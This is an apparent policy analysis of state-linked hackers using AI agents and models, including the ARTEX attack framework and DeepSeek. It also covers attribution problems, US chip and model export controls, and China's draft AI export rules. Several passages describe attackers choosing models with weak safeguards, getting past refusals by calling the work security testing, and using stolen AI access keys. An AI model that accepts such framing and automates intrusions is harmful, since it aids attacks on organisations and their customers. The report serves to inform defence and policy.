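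Microsoft attributed a separate ARTEX campaign to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state. The group's best-known victim was ConnectWise, an American company whose cloud backup application had access to thousands of customers' accounts. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) reports that in several cases the hackers gained high-level access less than three hours after their first sign-in attempt.

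In the ConnectWise break-in, the hackers tried to enter the systems of 2,250 customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). Huntress, a security company that detected the activity before Microsoft identified who was behind it, confirmed unauthorised entry to 162 corporate accounts, Infobae reports. Some reports exaggerate the number of victims. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that the break-in gave access to more than 2,250 customers. ConnectWise found no sign that the attackers had compromised its stored backups.

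ConnectWise was also slightly more cautious than Microsoft about who was responsible. Its chief executive, Manny Rivelo, said "it appears" a state-aligned Chinese group carried out the attack (*Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*, 2026). He based this on Microsoft's analysis and evidence available to ConnectWise. Neither company's attribution shows which model Storm-0940 used, because ARTEX works with any of them.

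In early December, American officials said that hackers tied to China had most likely used ARTEX to break into systems used by the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the New York Times report, says the significance of the breaches was unclear. The CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse public information. The FBI's November alert on ARTEX does not connect the tool to these breaches or blame China for them, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. China's embassy said that the country opposes hacking and accused others of using cybersecurity to smear it, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Until the US government publishes its evidence, this attribution is weaker than those for Vapor Panda and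 Storm-0940.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) also lists two other Chinese groups, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, and two North Korean groups as users of the tool. Salt Typhoon is known for breaking into American telephone companies, but the White House confirmed those intrusions in 2024, long before ARTEX existed.

Some attacks from China come from outside the state. CrowdStrike thinks a China-based individual was probably behind attacks on South Korean financial institutions that used ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The FBI said those attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. Google's threat researchers have also seen extortion gangs use ARTEX. Rohit Nambiar, one of the researchers, said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved.

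### The Russian evidence

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malware that it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. Once on a victim's computer, the malware prompted Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model to generate commands, then ran them to collect documents and information about the machine. People wrote the malware, chose Ukrainian government targets and emailed it to them. The model supplied only short commands that a competent programmer could have written in advance, so the case looks more like an experiment than an operation that depended on AI.

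Earlier, in February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said APT28 had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar, and for help with simple programming. Another Russian group, Ember Bear, used generative AI to spread pro-Russian narratives, according to CIOL's *CrowdStrike* (2025), but that is propaganda rather than hacking.

No published case appears to involve GigaChat or a Yandex model. Russian hackers could be using them unnoticed, although better open models are available.

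### Why hackers choose DeepSeek

The Taiwanese research company TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from several groups affiliated with the Chinese government. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that one group used DeepSeek to write exploits and another used it to map a company's internet domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. A fourth, Slime22, used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's network after breaking in.

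TeamT5 also said that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. AI probably helped, but the groups may also have gained staff or been assigned more targets. The count of attacks also does not show how many succeeded.

Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said hackers like DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak safeguards. He said Western models are "highly sought-after", but getting past their safeguards takes much more effort. The researchers had not recorded any attack using Moonshot's Kimi K3, a stronger model that they believed was too expensive for hackers to run.

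The FBI found a similar preference when it examined ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of ability and cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the work as security testing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also did well in independent tests of web attacks, which are much closer to what ARTEX does than browser exploits are.

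Cost matters because agents process so much text. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens. At the rates UK AISI calculated for its cyber range, that would cost roughly $640 with GLM-5.2, $1,190 with Claude Opus, and much less than either with DeepSeek. An intelligence service could easily pay $1,190 to get into a foreign ministry, but 200 intrusions of that length would cost about $240,000 with Claude, which could matter to a small contractor.

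These cases suggest that operators choose whatever model is good enough, cheap and unlikely to refuse their requests. The model's country of origin seems to matter less, since Chinese groups have used Claude and ChatGPT even though Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies. A Chinese model does have the practical advantage that no American company can close the account.

### Military and intelligence customers

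China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations, including AI companies, to assist intelligence work, and its 2023 rules on generative AI give the authorities access to training data and model parameters (Remler, 2026). Remler argues in *Red Lines* that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse the party, although practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of civilian technology.

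This shows what the state could demand, but not whether it has demanded anything. The question matters little for open-weight models, which an intelligence service can use without asking the developer.

Purchasing records offer some evidence of demand from the Chinese military. In June 2025, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for the military and related defence organisations. Reuters could not verify the figure. The same month, the security company Recorded Future concluded in *Artificial Eyes* that the Chinese military had probably adapted both Chinese and foreign models for intelligence work. Reuters had reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military built an intelligence tool on Llama, Meta's freely available model.

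This evidence is mostly about collecting and analysing information, and does not show the military buying a model to break into networks. A buyer that mentions DeepSeek in a tender could also just want software that is compatible with DeepSeek.

State hackers can also get AI-assisted tools from contractors. The security company CyCraft found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up with about ten employees that sold hacking software for 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $44,000 to $74,000). The start-up had used ChatGPT while working on a tool to decrypt Signal messages stolen from an employee in an attack on a Western think tank. The Straits Times reports that the start-up's customers included at least four hacking groups. One group's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says is backed by the Chinese government. State-linked groups can therefore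 benefit from a model even when no ministry has published a tender for one.

### Why a private copy leaves less evidence

When hackers use Claude or ChatGPT, the provider can see the account, the requests and the answers, which is how Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the 2025 operation. If hackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no outside company has those records. The victim's logs may show commands arriving too fast for a person to have typed, but they usually don't show which model generated them.

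Hackers can also use an open-weight model through someone else's service, as APT28 did with Qwen through Hugging Face. The host may then have records useful to investigators. A Chinese developer that runs its own service could have such records too, but foreign investigators would struggle to get them.

ARTEX makes this harder because its users can switch between models. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that no single company can see all of the tool's activity or restrict it with its own safeguards. Amazon also found an ARTEX campaign that stole access keys for AI services and used them to pay for further thefts, so a provider's records could point to a key's owner instead of the hackers. Amazon attributed the ARTEX activity it observed to various China-linked groups, with moderate confidence.

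These differences skew the evidence towards closed American services. Suppose hackers used American services in 100 operations and private copies of Chinese models in another 100. If investigators identified the model in half of the first group and a tenth of the second, the public would hear of 50 cases involving American services and ten involving Chinese models. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the count precisely.

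Most of what is known about hackers' use of Chinese models comes from the attackers' own records and systems. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts, TeamT5 obtained logs, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. This evidence has partly offset the earlier bias, but it overrepresents careless operators. Not all of the exposed panels belong to state hackers, and some may not belong to attackers at all.

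Noisy attacks are also easier to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that tools like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security. An intelligence service that worked slowly and used a private model for one difficult step in an otherwise manual operation would be much less likely to appear in any company's threat report.

Investigators who identify the model still have to work out who was using it. Chinese state hackers often send their traffic through chains of hacked routers and rented servers. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) describes one such network, LapDogs, which had more than 1,000 infected devices when researchers first exposed it. The security company Cisco Talos thinks one group builds these networks for others to use, so finding the builder may not reveal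 the attacker.

Researchers found LapDogs again because its operators reused file names from their old servers. AI agents could make such habits rarer, since the same tool produces similar commands for every user. For the same reason, ARTEX's Chinese origin is weak evidence of who is using it, as the North Korean cases show.

Kaspersky described another AI-assisted campaign, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand, then used an AI agent to help them gain control of administrators' accounts within three to four days. Notes in the code and the use of a Chinese online service suggested that the operators spoke Chinese, but Kaspersky did not link them to any known group.

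## Have American export controls slowed Chinese cyber capability?

American chip controls limit what Chinese companies can train and run. They have probably slowed Chinese AI development in general, but there is little evidence that they have held back hacking ability in particular. For less than three weeks in June 2026, the US government also imposed an export control on Anthropic that limited which of its models foreigners could use. This cut off security teams that used the models for defence and probably had little effect on Chinese developers.

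### What Nvidia may sell to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and still bars exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chinese customers may buy the older H200 only if the Commerce Department grants a licence. In January 2026, the H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, set the current terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January, it has decided case by case whether to license exports to China of chips below set limits on calculating speed and memory bandwidth, including the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It previously refused these applications by default. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American customers' orders, and may ship China at most half as many of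 the chips as it sells in the United States. An American laboratory must test each shipment. The US government also takes 25% of the sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

Chinese officials have also limited these purchases, telling some technology companies that they would approve H200 orders only in special circumstances, such as university research. But Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. It is unclear how many H200s have reached China under these licences.

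The controls also apply to Chinese companies abroad. A company whose ultimate parent is Chinese needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it wants to install them, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement dates from 2023, but some companies may have ignored or misunderstood it. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese companies bought Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

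### Renting, smuggling and buying from Huawei

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented machines could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ByteDance and Alibaba trained models in South-East Asian data centres. Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI* reports that DeepSeek had collected a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans and trained its models in China.

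A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this route. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also applies to Russian companies, and it covers linked data centres, rentals through a middleman and chips already installed. Operators with existing Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut them off.

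The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that files monthly reports. The National Law Review's detailed account mentions no change to the H200 terms.

It is too early to measure the effect. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It says Chinese laboratories may respond by training models at home and running them abroad.

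Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the H200's price of around $27,000, the $3.2 billion gap would buy at most 120,000 chips. SemiAnalysis gives a much larger figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s in 1.1 gigawatts, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts would be about 950,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI looked at only one route over two years, which could explain some of the difference, but the true number remains very uncertain.

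Some of China's best-known models may depend on such chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Blackwell chips. The companies could have rented the chips legally at the time, so his claim would not prove smuggling even if it is true.

Chinese-made chips are the remaining alternative. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*).

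Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Together, these advantages give Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. By 2028, Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output would still be about 100 times Huawei's.

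### A gap of 25 times

The largest Chinese training runs have used about 2×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk (2026) cited in October. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run anywhere, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 25 times as much. The current gap is probably larger, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and American companies rarely publish these figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic used about 1.3×10^27 FLOP for Mythos 5, which would be 65 times the Chinese figure. Anthropic has not disclosed the number.

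The gap in ability is much smaller than these figures suggest. Training compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a 25-fold gap equals two years of growth. But Chinese models have trailed American ones in general ability by an average of only seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, compute grows 2.6-fold in seven months, so Chinese developers must get more out of each calculation or gain some of their models' ability in other ways, such as distillation or copying published methods.

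Moonshot, for example, said that design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3* (2026). If that figure is accurate, the design changes alone provided as much improvement as nearly seven months of growth in training compute.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that developers use most of their research computing on work other than the final training run, such as experiments and runs they never release. In one year, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A company with fewer chips can test fewer ideas, and the training figures for its released models don't reflect this disadvantage.

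### Did the controls cause the lag?

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. Companies' actions are stronger evidence of a shortage. They have ordered millions of H200s and paid to train models in other countries, which would make little sense if domestic chips met their needs.

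The export controls are only one of three causes of China's chip shortage that the analyst Kyle Chan listed in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China. The others were the lower performance and availability of Chinese chips and much less access to capital. Without the controls, Chinese start-ups could have bought Blackwell chips, but they would still have been bidding against American companies with far more money.

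The claim that export controls slowed Chinese AI is less convincing for hacking ability than for general ability. GLM-5.3's gains came from about a month of post-training, without a new base model. Training on security tasks also takes few chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Xiaomi's $2.6 million reinforcement learning bill would pay for about 1,800 chips for a month. The security tasks' 4% share would pay for about 70 chips, a number that no plausible export control could keep a Chinese company from obtaining.

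China's lag in cyber ability on short tasks also seems to have narrowed while the controls were in force, which makes it unlikely that chips were the main limit on that ability. The controls could still have slowed Chinese companies if distillation and better post-training more than offset their effect.

If a chip shortage affects Chinese models' cyber ability, it probably does so on long attacks, where they are further behind and a single attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. Training a model on such attacks would require thousands of attempts, each using far more compute than an attempt to trigger a single flaw. No published test can distinguish the effect of a chip shortage from that of a lack of suitable practice tasks.

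Nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without controls, but a rough calculation gives an idea of what more chips might have done. A million H200s would raise the AI computing installed in China during 2026 to 3.5 times what domestic chips alone would provide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Suppose that the 25-fold gap in training compute explains the whole seven-month lag, and that each doubling of computing adds the same amount of ability. The extra chips would then close this share of the lag:

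log 3.5 / log 25 ≈ 0.39

That is a little under three months. The estimate overstates the effect of the controls, because other factors contribute to the lag and because China also has rented and smuggled chips, so a million H200s would increase its real total by a smaller proportion. For exploit-writing, which depends heavily on practice tasks, the effect would probably be smaller still.

### Computing power for running agents

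Chips matter for running models as well as for training them. A government that wanted to run thousands of intrusions like Vapor Panda's, or search every widely used program for flaws, would need many chips for a long time. So would a company that offers its agents to millions of programmers.

Newer chips are particularly good at running agents. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A ban on the newest chips may therefore reduce the number of agents China can run by more than a comparison of raw computing capacity suggests.

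But a hacking group needs little computing power compared with a company training a leading model. The November rule sets a limit of about 750 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so 750 of them running at 40% of that speed would need about two years to complete a training run of 2×10^25 FLOP, though less precise arithmetic could halve the time. The limit is therefore fairly effective at preventing Chinese companies from renting enough chips in one place to train a leading model.

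Export controls do much less to prevent Chinese companies from running a model. Compressed to one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. A Chinese company could rent enough chips for more than 90 such servers without reaching the limit, and each server can work on many tasks at once.

Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to give large models their initial general training. Z.ai trained an image generator entirely on Chinese chips, but the model is small, at 16 billion parameters. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

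### Tighter controls or looser ones?

People who want tighter chip controls, such as the former White House official Saif Khan, think the American lead in computing is worth protecting and that loopholes are wasting it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. On this view, the controls have never been properly tested because Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad, so the narrowing lag is a reason to enforce the rules better.

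The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access, and senators are considering chip tracking and closer alignment with allies' rules, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

Opponents of the controls argue that scarcity has made Chinese companies more inventive and that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Days before the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, cited K3 to challenge the assumption that computing power determines ability. K3 is weaker evidence about cyber ability, because it was well behind the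 leading American models in that area.

Nvidia also said that the rules were leaving China to "rapidly growing foreign competitors". The company has an interest in saying so because it loses sales to the controls, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the same shift, with Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to train new ones.

China's push for self-reliance no longer depends on American restrictions. In 2025, its regulators told companies to stop ordering Nvidia chips, required new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic ones, and barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in its new data centres. China then limited H200 purchases after Washington agreed to allow them. Looser American rules would therefore be unlikely to end the push. The controls may well have strengthened it, but China was subsidising its chip industry long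 before 2022.

Supporters of the controls have the better case until at least 2028, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. If the controls eventually produce a Chinese competitor to Nvidia, the harm from that will come after 2028.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The other kind of control applies to models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports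 that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a program's code and fix the flaws. The company said the demonstration it saw had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a workaround. S&P Global reports that Kessler later defended the order as based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and pointed to CAISI as a source of the government's assessments. The government has not published the evaluation, so outsiders cannot judge which account is more accurate.

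On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some trusted American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to DW.

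### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security notes that the department had often sent such letters to chip companies. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented because it targeted the mere use of a model.

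Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. The first concerns exports for military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The second allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Neither provision settles whether a user receives an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so Lawfare found the order's legal framework plausible on its face. But the rule requires a "release" of the technology, and someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. BIS has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service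 outside the export rules.

The Commerce Department could reply that a user who collects enough answers can distil the model, so access amounts to a release. This argument is doubtful, according to Harvard Law Review, because the rules exempt finished programs from this kind of control even though an expert can, with considerable work, reconstruct source code from them. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving the question unresolved.

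The November chip rule avoids this problem because it restricts the supply of physical chips to a data centre according to how customers will use them. It also formally rescinded a Biden-era control, never enforced, on the weights of advanced closed models. The government's main remaining way to control models is to send individual letters like the one it sent to Anthropic.

### What the order cost defenders

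Security teams lost access to the models for up to 19 days. The partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for repairing important software, lost Mythos 5. So did the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which had received access only 11 days earlier, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. The partial restoration of access in late June covered American organisations, so European defenders probably waited until July. No public estimate exists of how many repairs this delayed.

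Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the research behind the alleged bypass at Anthropic's request. The researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review. She argued that nobody could meaningfully "fix" this behaviour, since a model that refuses to review code for flaws is less useful to the people who protect that code.

The order probably did little to slow Chinese development. Anthropic already barred Chinese-controlled companies from its service, though some had allegedly evaded the ban with fraudulent accounts. For 19 days, the closure stopped anyone from distilling the two models, but other American models remained available. Attackers who used Chinese open-weight models were unaffected.

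### Legal measures against distillation

White reports in *Eight Days in China* that on 22 April 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would restrict foreign organisations from using leading American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation. No such law appears to have taken effect by early December. September's advisory on Chinese distillation created no new penalties, so American developers still rely mostly on their terms of service and on closing suspicious accounts.

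A ban would be difficult to enforce against companies in China, which could keep using intermediaries and false names. The government could also put more of them on the Entity List, but that might not stop them. If the September advisory is right, Z.ai distilled American models that came out more than a year after the government listed the company.

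## What would China's own export controls cover?

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding large AI models and AI hacking tools to its list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and require a licence to export AI technology that finds software flaws. Companies would also need a licence to send the weights of their largest or highest-ranked models abroad. Foreigners could still use those models online, and the government says it would approve open-weight releases almost automatically. The proposal was still a draft in early December, although companies already have to register such exports.

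### Two entries on hacking

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the draft as Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. It would ban exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Six of the bans and 17 of the licence requirements would apply to AI, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

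The banned hacking technology is called 人工智能驱动的恶意代码生成与变异技术 ("AI-driven malicious-code generation and mutation technology"). Mutation means rewriting a malicious program so that security software no longer recognises it. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, the ban covers only technology that meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

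The draft would require a licence to export 人工智能辅助漏洞挖掘技术 ("AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology") above set benchmarks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give it as an example of a technology with both defensive and offensive uses, which the draft restricts instead of banning.

Exploit-writing is harder to classify, because an exploit isn't necessarily malware. The Beijing firm also lists AI-assisted network attacks among the banned technologies, which would probably cover a tool that builds exploits for use against government systems. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that happens to write good exploits.

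Other entries could cover hacking tools too. The draft would ban exports of high-performance agents used in highly sensitive settings such as defence. It would require licences for agent technology that exceeds set levels in planning tasks, using tools or coordinating several agents. A multi-agent system like Qihoo 360's Tulongfeng might therefore need a licence under two entries. The rest of the AI list covers areas such as chip design, large computing clusters, detecting faked images and translating minority languages.

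The catalogue covers only exports, so it would not stop a Chinese company from building any of these tools or a Chinese intelligence service from using them.

### Compute, size and ranking

For large models, the draft would control the "core technology", which includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods for faster training. A company would need a licence to export these if its model reached 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, or the world's top ten.

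ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the compute limit, and that the largest had used about a fifth of it. The limit is the same as in a 2023 order by President Biden and in California's AI safety law, SB 53. If the training compute of Chinese models grew fivefold a year, as it has for leading models, the first Chinese model would reach the limit in about a year.

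The size test already matters. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The name of one, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion at a time. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to Yandex's model, reaching the compute limit would take this many training tokens:

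10^26 / (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion

That is about six times the 28.5 trillion tokens on which Z.ai trained GLM-5's base model, so a compute test alone would miss very large Chinese models for some time. Developers could avoid the size test by stopping just below two trillion parameters, though this may not appeal to companies that want to grow. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

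The ranking test is the vaguest. A model meets it if it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export in public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations or large industrial platforms, in China or abroad. The ranking can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft names no ranking body, and existing bodies often rank models differently.

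Such a broad test could produce odd results. A cheap model with modest abilities could need a licence because many people use it, and another could need one because it ranked highly for safety. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is weak at writing exploits, but it came second on BB Arena's November list for web hacking, so it could meet the test if officials accepted that list. The same model could need a licence in the month of its release but not six months later, after ten newer models had overtaken it.

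Two further entries cover models of any size, depending on their training data. The draft would ban exports of models that companies train on China's "core data" and offer as services, and would require a licence to export those trained on "important data". China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Unpublished reports of software flaws seem to fit that definition, though neither law firm discusses them.

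Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exceptions for important data. One covers data that is legally available to the public. The other applies if the important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total and the developer meets several conditions, such as ensuring that the model does not reproduce it. For a model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 28.5 billion tokens, if officials count in tokens. Neither exception would excuse a model from the three other tests.

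The Straits Times describes the data and size conditions as parts of a single test, so a huge model trained on ordinary data would not be covered. Both law firms treat them as separate tests, so size alone would be enough for a model to be covered.

### What counts as sending a model abroad?

In the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted by IT之家, a Chinese technology site, the ministry said the main question is whether controlled technology moves from inside China to outside. This is how the draft would treat a model that needs a licence:

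| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Online, through an app, website or programming interface | Not controlled |
| As a "lightweight" version on a phone or other local device | Not controlled |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| As weights handed to a foreign customer | Licence required |
| As a new open-weight release | Automatic licence available |
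| As weights already published | Not controlled |

In June, the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export. China has taken the opposite position on online access, so a hacker abroad could use the strongest Chinese model through its developer's service without anyone applying for a licence, though the developer could filter and monitor that use.

A Chinese company that lets a foreign customer run a model's weights on the customer's own machines has exported the technology, even if the company keeps the intellectual property, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The firm also warns that calling a model a lightweight version may not exempt it from the controls, because the ministry has not defined the term. Developers publish compressed versions of very large models, and it is unclear how much compression would make a controlled model count as lightweight.

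Publishing weights on a public website is harder to fit into a law built around contracts, because there is no particular buyer and often no payment. The ministry's registration form has a field for exports made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, this may refer to open releases and to code shared within a company group, but exporters have to judge for themselves what to report.

According to Akin, the exemption for published technology applies to every AI entry on the list, including the banned ones. A malware generator already posted online would therefore fall outside the controls. This is a large gap, although an export rule could do little about such a tool. Copies of the Chinese attack framework ARTEX, for example, still circulate even though its author withdrew it.

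### Would open releases stay open?

The ministry promises that new open-weight releases will be 即报即出, roughly "cleared as soon as filed", and says the automatic licences would "basically" achieve this. The analyst Alex Colville told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Colville also warned that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies.

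Companies already have to register exports of listed technology in advance, and the draft would also make them apply for a licence if their model met one of the tests. Even if licences were granted automatically, officials who dislike a release could use either step to ask the company to wait. Nothing in the ministry's answers suggests that it plans to do so, but a company that depends on official goodwill would find such a request hard to ignore.

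The promise also applies only to technologies in the licence category, so a company could not rely on it to publish a malware generator that fell under the ban.

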